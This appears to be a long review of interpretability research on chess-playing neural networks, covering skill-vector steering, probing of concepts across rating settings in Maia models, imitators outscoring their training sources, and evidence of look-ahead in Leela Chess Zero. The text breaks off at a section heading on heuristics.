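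The edited networks then played Stockfish at its lowest level, rated about 1300. Some games began normally and others began with 20 random moves. Each figure below comes from 5,000 games, with a draw counting as half a win.

| Network and opening | No edit | Vector added | Vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 layers, normal | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| 8 layers, normal | 49.6% | 54.8% | 5.5% |
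| 16 layers, random | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |
| 8 layers, random | 15.7% | 31.3% | 3.6% |

The lower scores after subtracting the vector are weak evidence on their own, because many kinds of interference could make a network play worse. Interference is much less likely to improve a network's play by accident. Adding the vector multiplied the larger network's win rate after random openings by 2.6, without teaching the network anything new.

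### Why the vector helps more after random openings

In a blog post on these experiments, *Manipulating Chess-GPT's World Model*, Karvonen argues that the random moves make the network imitate weak players. A good player rarely opens with ten senseless moves, so the best prediction is that more bad moves will follow. The skill probe classified 99.4% of players in 4,000 games with random openings as weak.

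The probe result is suggestive, but the probe was trained on normal games and had only two possible outputs, so it might output "weak" whenever the activations are unusual. The higher win rate is better evidence. The vector is the difference between two averages that both came from normal games, so whatever they have in common cancels out. This leaves mostly the difference between strong and weak play, so the vector does not just push the activations back towards those of a normal game.

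There is less to gain in normal games. The players in the training games had an average rating of about 1690, while the larger network plays at about 1500. It is already imitating players better than itself, so pushing it towards even stronger players can't help much. This doesn't explain why the smaller, weaker network gained slightly more in normal games (5.2 points, compared with 2.7). Karvonen also reports the best result from several settings of the edit, which makes small gains look larger than they are.

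Adding the vector recovered only about half of the win rate that the larger network lost after random openings. *Manipulating Chess-GPT's World Model* leaves open whether the network plays unfamiliar positions poorly or a better edit would recover more. But the normal win rate of 69.6% is probably too high a target. Twenty random moves often leave one side well ahead, and if that side is equally likely to be the network or Stockfish, results should move towards 50% however well the network plays. The vector may therefore have recovered more than half of what was possible. Uneven positions alone can't explain the original drop, though, because they would not push the win rate below 50%.

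A network that plays badly in the unfamiliar positions after a random opening may therefore be correctly imitating a weak player. This doesn't explain illegal moves, because Lichess doesn't let players of any strength make them.

### Missing knowledge or unused knowledge?

Maia-2 allows a more controlled experiment, because researchers can change the rating input while keeping the position and the network's weights the same. Jiao and colleagues used this in a November 2026 study to compare two hypotheses about weak play. Suppose an enemy pawn attacks a knight, and Maia-2 moves the knight away when the rating is high but ignores the attack when it is low. One hypothesis is that the knowledge is missing at the low rating, so the activations no longer clearly show that the knight is in danger. The other is that the activations still show the danger, but this information has less influence on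 the move.

The team tested Maia-2 at all 11 of its rating settings, from below 1100 to 2000 and above, giving both players the same rating. They collected 1.15 million positions in which its top move was a blunder at the lowest setting, changed to the engine's best move at some higher setting, and did not change back.

They then wrote programs to check whether each of 172 concepts was present in each position. Of these, 128 concern whether a piece on a particular square has more attackers than defenders, with one concept per square for each side. The rest include forks, pins, exposed kings and control of open columns. In 93.6% of the positions, at least one concept marked a problem or opportunity that the low-rating move ignored and the high-rating move dealt with.

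The linear probes averaged about 96% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing, and this hardly changed with the rating. For a typical concept, the standard deviation of accuracy across the 11 settings was only 0.57 percentage points. A probe trained at the highest rating still scored about 93% on activations from the lowest, so the network also encodes the concepts in much the same way at every rating.

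These results are evidence against the idea that Maia-2 lacks knowledge of these concepts at low ratings, but its design made them likely. The rating enters only in the two transformer layers, so the earlier convolutional layers compute the same thing for a given position at every rating. A concept would be missing at low ratings only if the transformer layers removed it or made it harder to decode.

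Training also pushes the network to keep information about threats, even when the players it imitates often overlook them. If 30% of weak players rescue an attacked knight and 70% overlook the attack, the best prediction gives the rescue a probability of 0.30. The network can't make that prediction reliably unless it detects the attack.

Other concepts do seem to depend on the rating. In the original Maia-2 study, Tang and colleagues found that a probe for Stockfish's evaluation of the position became more accurate as the rating input rose. It was also less accurate after the transformer layers than before them. The accuracy of probes for simpler facts, such as whether the player still had both bishops, didn't vary with the rating.

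An evaluation combines many small advantages into one number, so it may lose precision more easily than a simple fact such as whether a knight is under attack. Maia-2 also learns to predict who will win, and the engine's evaluation is less useful for this in weak players' games, because a small advantage that decides a game between masters often makes no difference between beginners. Whatever the reason, the stable concept probes don't show that everything relevant to good play stays equally readable at low ratings.

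*Identifying Concepts Used by Human-Like Neural Network Chess Engines* also found that many concepts were easier to read from networks trained to imitate stronger players. When separate networks are each trained on games from a different level, as the nine in the original Maia were, one trained on weak players could lack a concept altogether, whereas Maia-2 uses the same weights for every rating.

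### Getting better moves from low-rating activations

A concept that can be read from inside the network might still be useless for choosing a move. To test this, Jiao and colleagues retrained Maia-2's policy head, which doesn't receive the rating directly, and kept the rest of the network fixed. For each of the 71 concepts with at least 500 suitable positions, they trained a separate head to choose the best move at all 11 ratings, then tested it on new positions involving the same concept.

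They also tried an intervention that did not change the policy head. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the output of Maia-2's last MLP and found the features that best matched each concept. They then amplified up to 20 of these features by a factor of 2 to 20 and let the network choose a move. As a control, they did the same with random features.

The table shows how often Maia-2's top move was the best move:

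| Rating setting | Original | Random features amplified | Concept features amplified | Head retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1200 | 14.4% | 16.3% | 42.7% | 82.8% |
| 1200–1399 | 44.3% | 45.6% | 57.3% | 85.4% |
| 1400–1599 | 62.1% | 62.9% | 69.8% | 87.0% |
| 1600–1799 | 77.9% | 78.1% | 81.9% | 88.3% |
| 1800–1999 | 89.4% | 89.4% | 90.7% | 91.2% |

The original figures partly result from how the team chose the positions. At the lowest setting, Maia-2's top move is a blunder in every position, so its accuracy there is zero. The first row averages that setting with the next one up, where Maia-2 must have found the best move about 29% of the time.

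A toy example shows how a new head can find better moves in unchanged activations. Let a be 1 when the knight is under attack, and let r be 1 at a high rating and −2 at a low one. Suppose the original head picks the move that rescues the knight when a + r is positive, and blunders otherwise. When the knight is under attack, the sum is 2 at the high rating and −1 at the low one, so the network blunders only at the low rating. A new head that uses 3a + r gets 4 and 1, so it rescues the knight at both ratings.

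The new heads might have succeeded by learning patterns specific to the low-rating activations, so Jiao and colleagues trained another set using only activations from the highest rating. These heads still found the best move 80.0% of the time in the lowest band, and in every band they were within 2.9 points of the heads trained on all ratings. Maia-2's original head also picks the best move in all these positions at the highest rating, but it usually fails at the lowest. Evidently, many heads can find the best move at high ratings, and imitation training produced one whose choice changes with the rating.

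### How much do the Maia-2 experiments prove?

The retrained heads have an advantage over the original because each is trained and tested only on positions where a particular concept matters and the best move responds to it. For example, if the concept is that Black's piece on e5 has too few defenders, the best move in all of these positions exploits that, normally by capturing on e5. A head could do well by raising the score of every capture on that square. It would still need to identify a piece that can make the capture, but it wouldn't need to evaluate whether capturing is a good move.

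This problem affects most of the heads. Only 28 of the 172 concepts don't refer to a particular square, so at least 43 of the 71 heads must have learned from positions that share a relevant square.

Jiao and colleagues tested each head on positions chosen for other concepts. In all but the lowest band, the heads did worse on these positions than the original head, on average. The team takes this as evidence that the heads got better at using one concept, not at chess in general. But a head that had only learned to favour captures on e5 would also do worse on those positions. The comparison rules out a general improvement, but it doesn't show that the low-rating activations encode which move is best.

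This objection applies less to the feature experiment, because the network's own policy head turned the amplified features into a move. The researchers still had to choose a relevant concept for each position, and they tuned the strength of the edit to produce as many best moves as possible on the training positions. But random features tuned the same way raised accuracy only from 14.4% to 16.3%. The 42.7% result is therefore better evidence of unused knowledge than the higher 82.8% result.

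The edit doesn't completely separate the two hypotheses, though. It changed the average accuracy of the concept probes by only 0.86 points, which the team takes to mean that the encoded knowledge stayed about the same. But a probe only detects whether a concept is present, and it can be accurate whether the signal is weak or strong. A low rating might weaken a concept's signal while leaving it readable, and amplifying the feature would then restore the signal's strength. Comparing the average strength of each concept's signal at different ratings would test this.

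Best-move accuracy also ignores how close the choice was. If Maia-2 gives the blunder a probability of 0.42 and the best move 0.40, the position counts as a failure, but a slight change can make it count as a success. The original output already contained much of the information about the better move, since a probability of 0.40 means that many weak players would find it. The random edits show that the order rarely changes by chance, but reporting the best move's original probability would show how large a change each position needed.

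The choice of positions limits how widely the result applies. Maia-2 solves every position in the experiment at its highest rating, so its weights must be able to produce the right move. The experiment doesn't cover blunders that Maia-2 makes at every rating. Among positions with engine evaluations, Tang and colleagues found that about 22% had a single switch from a worse move to the best one. In the newer study, about half the positions with such a switch began with a blunder. Very roughly, the findings concern one position in ten. Testing on new positions guards against memorisation, but none of the controls shows that the result holds for the remaining positions.

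The controls also don't address what the concepts leave out. A program can identify all 172 from the current board without looking ahead, but many moves are blunders only because of a reply two or three moves later. Maia-2 also receives the board and learns to output the legal moves, which makes concepts such as "can capture the queen" especially easy for a probe to read. Jiao and colleagues acknowledge that plans and long-term judgements need separate tests. They don't report probes on an untrained Maia-2, so we don't know how much of the 96% comes from training.

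So Maia-2 retains many basic facts about the position when it imitates weak players, and at least some of its blunders come from how it uses those facts. We can't conclude that it computes the best move and then plays a different one.

Jiao and colleagues draw two lessons from this. A simulated student may make a beginner's mistakes while encoding facts a real beginner would miss, so realistic mistakes don't show that it accurately models what a real student knows. And testing an AI system under one set of instructions may underestimate what it can do under another. They don't claim that language models work the same way, or that weak answers are a sign of deliberate concealment.

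### Higher ratings shift Maia-3's computation deeper

Litman studied how the rating changes where in Maia-3 the computation that affects a move takes place. The earlier post *When does a chess transformer see a knight fork* predicted that tactical ideas would appear in earlier layers at higher ratings. Litman reported the opposite in September 2026.

The experiment used the 23-million-parameter Maia-3, which has eight layers, numbered 0 to 7, with 16 attention heads in each. For each of four pieces (pawn, bishop, knight and rook), Litman found 500 positions in which that piece could fork the king and queen. At 19 ratings from 700 to 2500, the experiment removed each head in turn and measured how much the score of the forking move changed. These changes determine the causal centre of mass:

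centre = Σ (ℓ × mₗ) / Σ mₗ

where ℓ is the number of a layer and mₗ is the total size of the changes caused by removing its heads one at a time, ignoring whether each change was up or down. Suppose removing heads in layer 2 causes changes that add up to 3, and in layer 5 they add up to 1. The centre is (2 × 3 + 5 × 1) / 4 = 2.75. If the total for layer 5 grows to 3 and layer 2 stays the same, the centre moves to 3.5. It can therefore move deeper without the earlier layers doing any less.

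As the rating rose from 700 to 2500, the centre moved deeper by 0.52 layers for pawn and rook forks, 0.55 for bishop forks and 0.88 for knight forks. For every piece, it moved deeper at each of the 18 rating steps. These figures cover only positions where the fork was the network's top move at every rating, so they don't reflect a change in its choice of move.

The centre also moved deeper at higher ratings for moves that became less likely, so greater confidence in forks does not seem to explain the shift. The centre moved by 0.22 to 0.29 layers for the network's most likely alternative to the fork, and by 0.21 to 0.32 layers for blunders that left a piece open to capture.

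Litman found a similar result without removing heads, by applying the policy head to the residual stream at intermediate points, as if the network had finished. The point where the fork's score first passed 75% of its final value also came later at higher ratings.

Some of the shift may not affect which move the network chooses, because adding the same amount to every move's score changes the fork's score but leaves the probabilities unchanged. The comparison with other moves in the same position is therefore more informative. Knight forks shifted by 0.51 layers more than the best alternative move did, so a general change in the scores doesn't explain the whole shift.

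The additional shift depended more on the type of move than on the puzzle's difficulty. Puzzles that required checkmate in one, two or three moves showed similar shifts, so a deeper centre doesn't mean that the network looks further ahead. To see which part of a fork was responsible, Litman edited the boards so that the same knight move gave check without attacking the queen, or attacked the queen without giving check. The shift was 0.40 layers for the check alone and 0.34 for the attack alone, compared with 0.86 for the full fork, so the network seems to treat a fork as more than a check and an attack that happen together.

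The centre seems to move because the network adds later, more specialised computation at higher ratings, while the earlier computation stays largely the same. One head in layer 2 contributed about the same amount to forks at every rating. For knight forks, one head in layer 5 and another in layer 7 contributed four to eight times as much at a rating of 2500 as at 700. The layer 5 head seems to connect the square of a valuable piece with squares from which a knight could fork it and another piece.

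That description of the heads that become more important at high ratings is tentative, because they may turn out to have broader roles. The head that suppresses aimless knight moves in the smallest Maia-3 at first looked like a fork detector, because removing it lowered the score of knight forks by an average of 2.78, while removing any other head in the same layer changed the score by no more than 0.14. But *Fork around and find out* reports that removing the head barely affected forks by pawns. It was responding to how useful a knight move was, and forks were just the most useful knight moves.

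### Do the two results fit together?

Maia-2 encodes the same basic concepts at every rating, and in Maia-3 an early head contributes about the same amount to forks at every rating. In both networks, the rating may mainly affect how later layers use this information. If so, when the king and queen are exposed to a fork, the later layers would raise the fork's score less at a low rating than at a high one.

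But the Maia-3 result is also consistent with the model lacking some knowledge at low ratings. If a later head works out which square would allow a fork, but only at high ratings, the low-rating activations may not contain that square in usable form. Maia-2's probes could not detect this gap, because they test whether a piece is already forking others, while Litman studied moves that would create a fork. A network could encode every existing fork at all ratings and still fail to compute a possible one at low ratings.

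Maia-3 is a better model for studying missing knowledge because Monroe and colleagues add the ratings at the input, where they can affect every layer. Probing each layer at each rating for squares that allow a fork would distinguish between two explanations. If the probe were equally accurate at 700 and 2500, the later heads would be using information that is always there. If it failed at 700, the network would be leaving out part of the computation when it imitates weak players.

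About half or more of the shift in Maia-3 took place between ratings of 700 and 1100, depending on the piece. Maia-2 puts everyone below 1100 into a single group, so its 11 settings probably miss much of the range in which Maia-3 changes most, although the two networks' rating scales aren't identical.

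## Can an imitator outplay the people it copied, and does it look ahead?

A model trained on people's moves could go beyond copying in two ways. It could play better than anyone whose games it learned from, or it could work out the consequences of a move before choosing it. Either can happen without the other. A model might avoid its sources' mistakes by averaging their choices, without looking ahead, and a model that looks ahead well might still predict the blunder a weak player would make.

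### Outplaying the sources by majority vote

*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) defines its title as a model scoring higher than the best of the people who produced its training data. (This is a different team from the developers of Allie.) A blog post about the paper, also titled *Transcendence* (Zhang and Malach, 2024), compares such a model to a beginner playing in front of an auditorium full of players rated 1000. Before each move, everyone shouts a suggestion and the beginner plays the loudest one. Each player in the audience blunders now and then, but they rarely all blunder at once, so the beginner may play better than any of them.

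A model can take a similar vote by sampling its moves at a low temperature. The temperature T changes the model's probabilities p like this:

p_T(move) = p(move)^(1/T) / Σ p(m)^(1/T)

where the sum runs over all the possible moves m. At a temperature of 1, the model chooses each move as often as it expects people to. Lower temperatures shift probability towards the most popular moves, and as T approaches 0 the model always plays its top-ranked move.

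Suppose that in some position players find the best move 40% of the time and spread their errors evenly over four other moves, at 15% each. A model that copies them exactly also finds the best move 40% of the time. At a temperature of 0.5, the exponent 1/T is 2, so the formula squares each probability. The best move gets

0.40² / (0.40² + 4 × 0.15²) = 0.16 / 0.25 = 0.64

and a model that always takes the top move scores 100%. (The paper's own formula uses the exponential of p/T instead. That would give the best move only 24% at a temperature of 1, but both formulas pick the top move as T approaches 0, which is all the proofs need.)

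Zhang and colleagues prove that a low temperature is necessary for the model to outscore the best player if every player is equally likely to supply the move in each position. At a temperature of 1, the model's expected score is then the average of the players' scores, which can't be higher than the best player's. Lowering the temperature far enough lets the model outscore the best player whenever its top-ranked moves score higher overall than that player does.

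An imitator that always takes its most probable move can outplay even a single player it copied, if that player usually finds the best move but sometimes plays at random. It can also outplay a group of players with different strengths. Suppose two players each know the best move in half of all positions, with no overlap, and otherwise choose at random among ten moves. Each finds the best move 55% of the time. In any position, the average of their move probabilities is 0.55 for the best move and 0.05 for every other move, so an imitator that learns this average and always takes the top move is right every time.

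The vote fails when players tend to make the same mistake. Suppose 30% find the best move, 60% make one particular blunder and 10% make another. A model that copies these frequencies plays the best move 30% of the time. At a temperature of 0.5 it does so about 20% of the time, and if it always takes the top move, it never does. Such positions aren't rare. Jiao and colleagues collected more than a million in which Maia-2's top choice at its lowest rating setting was a blunder. Whether a low temperature helps over a whole game depends on how much of the players' weakness comes from scattered errors rather than shared ones.

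### Three models with capped ratings

To test the theory, Zhang and colleagues trained 50-million-parameter transformers on Lichess games from 2023. Like Chess-GPT, the models read games one character at a time, and they weren't given the players' ratings. One learned only from players rated up to 1000, another from players rated up to 1300, and a third from players rated up to 1500. Each then played 100 games against Stockfish at each of three levels. The team had estimated the levels' ratings at about 1550, 1840 and 2140 by having Stockfish play Maia bots on Lichess.

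At a temperature of 0.001, the models with caps of 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500, well above all the players they had learned from. The model with a cap of 1500 did not exceed its cap.

The improvement came mainly from a small number of positions. In 100 games by the model capped at 1000, always taking its top move raised the expected chance of winning by an average of 2.15 percentage points per move, compared with sampling at temperature 1. In many positions it made little difference, but in some it added more than 5 points. The share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice rose from 22.6% to 29.6%. This fits the idea that weaker players often play reasonably until they make a serious mistake, and that always taking the top move removes some of those mistakes.

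In most middlegame positions, though, the model can't learn the majority's choice directly, because after about the fifteenth turn nearly every position occurs only once in the training games. It has to use other players' moves in similar positions to estimate what they would have done.

### Why the strongest sources were the hardest to beat

Zhang and colleagues suggest that the model capped at 1500 failed because its sources made less varied choices. In their description, a player rated 1000 resembles a player rated 1500 who makes random errors, but a player rated 1500 doesn't resemble a 2000-rated player in the same way. To measure variety, they took positions that occurred more than 100 times in a sample of a million games and calculated the normalised entropy of the moves played:

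H = −Σ p log₂ p / log₂ N

where N is the number of legal moves. H is 0 if everyone plays the same move and 1 if players choose all legal moves equally often. As expected, average entropy fell as the rating cap rose.

This only weakly supports the explanation. Positions that common come mostly from openings and endgames, while many decisive blunders happen in between. Entropy also rises when players disagree about equally good moves, and voting doesn't improve play in those cases. A better measure would compare how often the most popular move is the best one with how often a typical player finds the best move.

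The ratings suggest another explanation. All three models ended up at about 1500, and so did the larger Chess-GPT, which is the same size as these models but learned from stronger players. Networks of this size that read games as text may have trouble getting much past 1500 whoever they learn from, perhaps because they sometimes lose track of the pieces. If so, the model capped at 1500 failed because of this limit, not because its sources made too few scattered errors for a vote to remove. Training a larger network, or one that receives the board as input, on the same capped games would separate the two explanations.

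The original Maia networks do receive the board, and they always play their top-ranked move. Zhang and Malach report that the network trained on players rated 1100 to 1200 consistently plays at about 1500, which inspired their study. So the effect at low ratings doesn't depend on one type of network.

Zhang and colleagues describe the effect as removing errors, and say it provides no evidence that a model can find solutions beyond a human expert. The skill vector that Karvonen added to Chess-GPT also improves play, but does so by making the network imitate the stronger players in its training games.

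### Other ways to exceed the sources

A follow-up, *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), covers cases where errors aren't scattered and distinguishes three ways an imitator can exceed its sources. Skill denoising is the majority vote. Skill selection means following whichever sources are best in a given situation, and skill generalisation means combining knowledge that no single source has in full.

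Skill selection can work even at a temperature of 1. Suppose one chess player finds the best move in 90% of positions from opening A but only 10% of positions from opening B, and another player has the opposite strengths. Over an even mix of positions, each scores 50%. If both play their good opening nine times as often as their bad one, then 90% of the training moves in each opening come from the player who understands it. A model that copies those moves exactly scores

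0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

or 82%. The earlier proof doesn't rule this out, because it assumed that both players were equally likely to supply the move in every position. For two sources, a and b, Abreu and colleagues show that exceeding both at a temperature of 1 requires

E[(r_a − r_b)(g_a − g_b)] > 0

where r is how well each source does in a situation, g is the share of the training data there that comes from that source, and E is the average over situations. The better source in a situation must therefore tend to be the one that appears more often. This probably happens to some extent in chess, because players choose openings they know.

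The experiments used language models and invented facts instead of games. In the denoising test, each of 100 simulated sources had 20% of the facts right and made independent errors about the rest, yet the model trained on their writing answered more than 80% of questions correctly. In the selection test, sources knew as little as 1% of the facts. When there were enough sources and each wrote mostly about what it knew, the model's accuracy was almost perfect.

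Questions that tested generalisation were much harder. They required combining two facts that no single source contained together, such as where a person was born and who governs that place. The model got at most 37% of them right when it answered directly, compared with about 20% for a simple shortcut based on which names and relations often appear together. Its accuracy rose above 60% when it wrote out the intermediate fact first.

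In chess, generalisation would mean finding a strong move by combining ideas when no single player in the training games knew all of them. The models with capped ratings provide no evidence of this, since voting can explain their results. Abreu and colleagues also note that their scheme does not cover the discovery of entirely new skills.

### Future moves inside Leela

The best evidence that a chess network looks ahead comes from Leela Chess Zero. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studied Leela's policy network without the search program that normally runs alongside it. The network has 15 layers and, like Maia-3, treats each square as a token.

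In one of the puzzles, White's only winning move is to put a knight on g6. Black has to take it with a pawn, and White's rook then gives checkmate on h4. If the network computes this sequence, its activations should contain information about the rook's move before the knight has moved, and its choice of the knight move should depend on that information.

The researchers tested this with activation patching. They altered each puzzle slightly, for example by adding or removing a piece, and ran the network on both versions. They then copied the activations for one square at one layer from the altered run into the original run, and measured how much this lowered the log odds of the right first move. They chose alterations that strongly affected the network but hardly affected a weaker version of Leela, so that the test would detect more than simple rules of thumb.

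At layer 10, replacing the activations for the square where the player's next move would land (h4 in the example) lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. As expected, the altered square and the landing square of the first move also matter. Replacing the activations for the most influential of the other 61 squares in each puzzle lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average, which would reduce 50% to about 37%.

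Jenner and colleagues also found part of the mechanism. An attention head in layer 12 often carries information from the landing square of the player's next move to the landing square of the current one. The head has 64 × 64 = 4,096 attention weights, one for each pair of squares. Setting the weight between those two landing squares to zero lowered the log odds of the right move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles, a much larger effect than setting the other 4,095 to zero together.

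Other heads follow how a particular piece moves. In puzzles with longer solutions, the researchers stopped the rook, knight and bishop heads from carrying information out of the square where the corresponding piece would land next. This lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of those puzzles. The network seems to use these heads to work out what the piece would do once it arrived.

A probe given the landing square of the first move identified the landing square of the player's next move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% on a network with random weights.

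These results come from about 22,500 puzzles, selected from 900,000 because Leela solved them and the weaker version didn't. They show that the network uses information about future moves in difficult tactical positions, but not how often it does so in ordinary games.

### Calculation or pattern recognition?

A square can matter without the network simulating any moves. The network might have learned that a knight sacrifice on g6 tends to work when the enemy king is trapped and a rook can reach h4, both of which are visible on the current board.

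*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the tests to longer sequences. The landing squares of the fifth and seventh moves, counting both players' moves, also affected Leela's choice, though the effect weakened for moves further ahead and varied with the type of position. The same head in layer 12 seemed to carry information back from these later moves when the squares formed a similar pattern.

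Cruz also tested 609 positions with two almost equally good lines of play. Disturbing the square of a later move in one line often made the network more likely to start the other line. This is what we would expect if the network compared the two lines rather than following only one.

The evidence that the network uses the opponent's replies is weaker. Calculating ahead requires considering them, but replacing the activations for the squares where they land had little direct effect unless the player's own moves used the same squares. Probes could still read information about the replies. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the replies may matter less because they are usually obvious in these puzzles. Cruz concludes that the tests can't settle whether the network plans or uses sophisticated pattern matching.

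Pattern recognition and look-ahead may not be entirely separate, because a network with 15 layers can't run an open-ended search. A useful test would compare pairs of positions with the same attacking pattern, where a distant piece gives the opponent a good defence in only one of the two. A network that relied on the pattern would tend to choose the attack in both.

### Finding the right move and playing another

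Leela doesn't always play the right move, even when it has the information it needs. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) applied the policy head to the output of every layer and found 8,648 difficult puzzles in which an earlier layer ranked the right move first but the final layer didn't.

Jenner and colleagues' tests gave similar results on these puzzles. The landing square of the player's next move still affected the probability of the right move, and a probe identified that next move up to 79% of the time, compared with 90% in puzzles the network solved. Most solutions required a sacrifice, but in 68.3% of cases the network chose a quiet move instead.

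Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the last layers are biased toward safe play. They calculated a change to the activations that would make the network give less weight to the opponent's threats, and applied it at layer 13. The network then solved 71.7% of these puzzles. On a more general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change led the network to solve 519 it had previously failed and fail 129 it had previously solved. Random changes of the same size had much less effect.

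This supports their explanation, but the change may just have made the network more aggressive, which tends to help in puzzles. In the general set, the changed network also solved 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had solved before, so not all of the improvement came from restoring answers the network had already found.

### Leela learned from search

These findings don't automatically apply to imitators, because Leela learned from a program that looks ahead. Its policy network, like AlphaZero's, learns to predict how a search divided its visits among the possible moves. If 700 of the search's 800 visits went to one move, the network's target for that move is 0.875. The version that Jenner and colleagues studied learned from searches run with an earlier model.

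Leela's policy network is in effect also an imitator, but of a search instead of people. When Sandmann and colleagues ran the original training search on the puzzles that the final layer got wrong, the search gave the right move 93.1% of its visits on average. Training on such targets strongly rewards a network for anticipating what a search would find.

People also look ahead, so training on their moves should also favor a network that looks ahead, but less strongly than training on a search's moves. Suppose a tempting sacrifice works in half the positions where it is possible, and a network can tell which half only by looking ahead. If a search chooses the sacrifice 90% of the time when it works and 2% of the time when it doesn't, looking ahead lowers the network's average loss by about 0.48. If people choose it 30% of the time when it works and 5% when it doesn't, the loss falls by only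 about 0.06, an eighth as much. The benefit should be smallest for weak players and fast games, and most of the Maia and Allie training games were fast.

### Copying an engine's evaluations

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, show how much a network can gain from copying a search. They took the positions from 10 million human games on Lichess and ignored which moves people played. Stockfish then spent 50 milliseconds on each legal move in each position, estimating the chance of winning after it, which produced 15.3 billion estimates. A transformer with 270 million parameters learned to predict these estimates, and in play it chose the move with the highest predicted chance of winning.

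The positions came from the same site as Maia's, so the network's advantage over a human imitator can't come from training on better players' games. It reached a grandmaster-level blitz rating of 2895 against people on Lichess. Only 1.33% of the test puzzles began from positions in its training set, so memorisation can't explain its puzzle results.

The table compares it with other systems. The ratings come from a separate tournament between programs, so they aren't comparable with Lichess ratings.

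| System | Searches during play | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained on Stockfish's estimates | No | 2299 | 95.4% |
| AlphaZero, policy network only | No | 1777 | 56.1% |
| AlphaZero, 400 simulations per move | Yes | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Leela, policy network only | No | 2292 | 88.6% |
| Leela, 400 simulations per move | Yes | 2858 | 99.6% |
| Stockfish, 50 milliseconds per legal move | Yes | 2711 | 99.8% |

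Strong play therefore doesn't require search during the game, although search still adds hundreds of rating points for AlphaZero and Leela. The network is also much weaker than the Stockfish version it learned from.

The network's Lichess rating was 2299 against other programs, much lower than against people. It also sometimes failed to make progress in won positions, because several moves looked equally certain to win. When its top five moves all had a predicted chance of winning above 99% and Stockfish's evaluation agreed, Stockfish chose among them, so some of the network's wins had help from a real search at the end.

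Ruoss and colleagues didn't examine how the network makes its estimates. It might look ahead internally, or it might recognise very many patterns that tend to go with Stockfish's evaluations. Jenner and colleagues think it could have learned something like Leela's look-ahead, since the two networks have similar designs and strength, but this is a guess. Strong play alone can't show that any network looks ahead, including one trained on human games.

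### What researchers have tested in imitators

There is good evidence that networks trained on human games can outplay weak players, but no comparable evidence that they look ahead. Nobody seems to have run Jenner and colleagues' tests for look-ahead on a Maia network or on a language model trained on human games.

The closest study of a chess language model is Davis and Sukthankar's *Decoding Chess Mastery*. They took one of Toshniwal and colleagues' 12-layer networks and applied its final output step after every layer, on the opening moves of 1,000 games. Early layers often ranked the eventual choice highly, but the top choice usually settled in the last three layers. By layer 9, the output was very similar to the final one, with a median cosine similarity of 0.92.

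Davis and Sukthankar suggest that the last five layers probably deal with long-term strategy, though they call the layers' function inconclusive. The experiment didn't test this, because it didn't probe for information about future moves. It also covered only the first five moves by each side, which players can often make from memory. To measure how far the network looks ahead, researchers would have to probe for later moves in tactical positions and then check whether the current choice depends on them.

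Litman compared Maia-3's shift to deeper layers at higher ratings with research showing that stronger human players plan further ahead. But the shift was no larger in puzzles with very long solutions, so it doesn't seem to reflect planning further ahead.

Indirect evidence suggests that imitators look ahead less than the strong players they copy. The accuracy tests showed that adding a search helps predict strong players' moves but not weaker players'. Adding a search also greatly improved Allie's results against strong opponents. If the network were already doing all the calculation that strong players do, a search should add much less. But part of the gain could come from better judgement of quiet positions rather than from looking ahead.

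Maia-3 would be a good network for a direct test. Its input and policy head work much like Leela's, so Jenner and colleagues' method should need few changes. Researchers could compare Maia-3 with the version that Monroe and colleagues trained on self-play games. They could choose puzzles that both networks solve, replace the activations for the square where a later move lands, and see whether Maia-3's first move depends on those activations as much as the other network's does.

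Maia-3's rating input allows another check. If the model learned to look ahead from people, the effect should be stronger when the input is set to 2500 than when it is set to 1000, even in positions where the model chooses the same move at both ratings.

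## Does any of this amount to understanding?

Networks trained on human chess moves encode the position, many tactical facts and something about the players' strength, and editing these encodings changes the moves they output. People can accept all of this and still disagree about whether such a network understands chess. Researchers have the same disagreement about language models. *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* (Mitchell, 2025) reports that language-processing researchers surveyed in 2022 split almost evenly on whether a model trained only on text could understand language "in some non-trivial sense".

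### Form without meaning

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argue that prediction alone can never be enough for understanding. They use "form" to mean anything observable about language, such as marks on a page. They define meaning as a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is what a speaker intends to convey with it, and understanding as working out i from e. These intentions concern things outside language, such as windows, birthdays or bank accounts. A model trained only on form receives the expressions without the intentions, so in their view it has "a priori no way to learn meaning".

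Bender and Koller illustrate this with two people stranded on separate islands who talk by telegraph. An octopus taps the cable, learns to predict the replies, then cuts the line and poses as one of the two. Small talk goes well. When the other islander describes how to build a coconut catapult, the octopus can only send the kind of praise that followed similar messages before. Later, a bear chases her, and she asks how to make a weapon from some sticks. The octopus has no useful answer, because it has never connected the words "bear" and "stick" with the things they refer to. Bender and Koller don't think more eavesdropping would help, since people always have new things to say.

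Another of Bender and Koller's examples is closer to board games. A model is trained on all the Java programs on GitHub, without any record of what the programs do, and then asked to run one. They call this test ridiculous because the code doesn't show how to execute it. But a list of Othello moves is a little like a program whose output is the board, and Othello-GPT learned to compute the board from such lists alone. That looks like what they ruled out.

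They could reply in two ways. First, they already concede that some Java code includes tests stating what a program should output, and that a learner able to interpret these tests would have part of what it needs. Later moves in an Othello game provide a similar clue, since a player can move to D6 only if that traps a disc. Second, they write that a model could perhaps learn a kind of "deep syntax" from form alone, which they don't count as meaning. The board inside Othello-GPT might be the deep syntax of move lists. On that view, it connects moves only with other moves, and the connection to discs on a board comes from the researchers who train the probes.

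### Heuristics in place of a model

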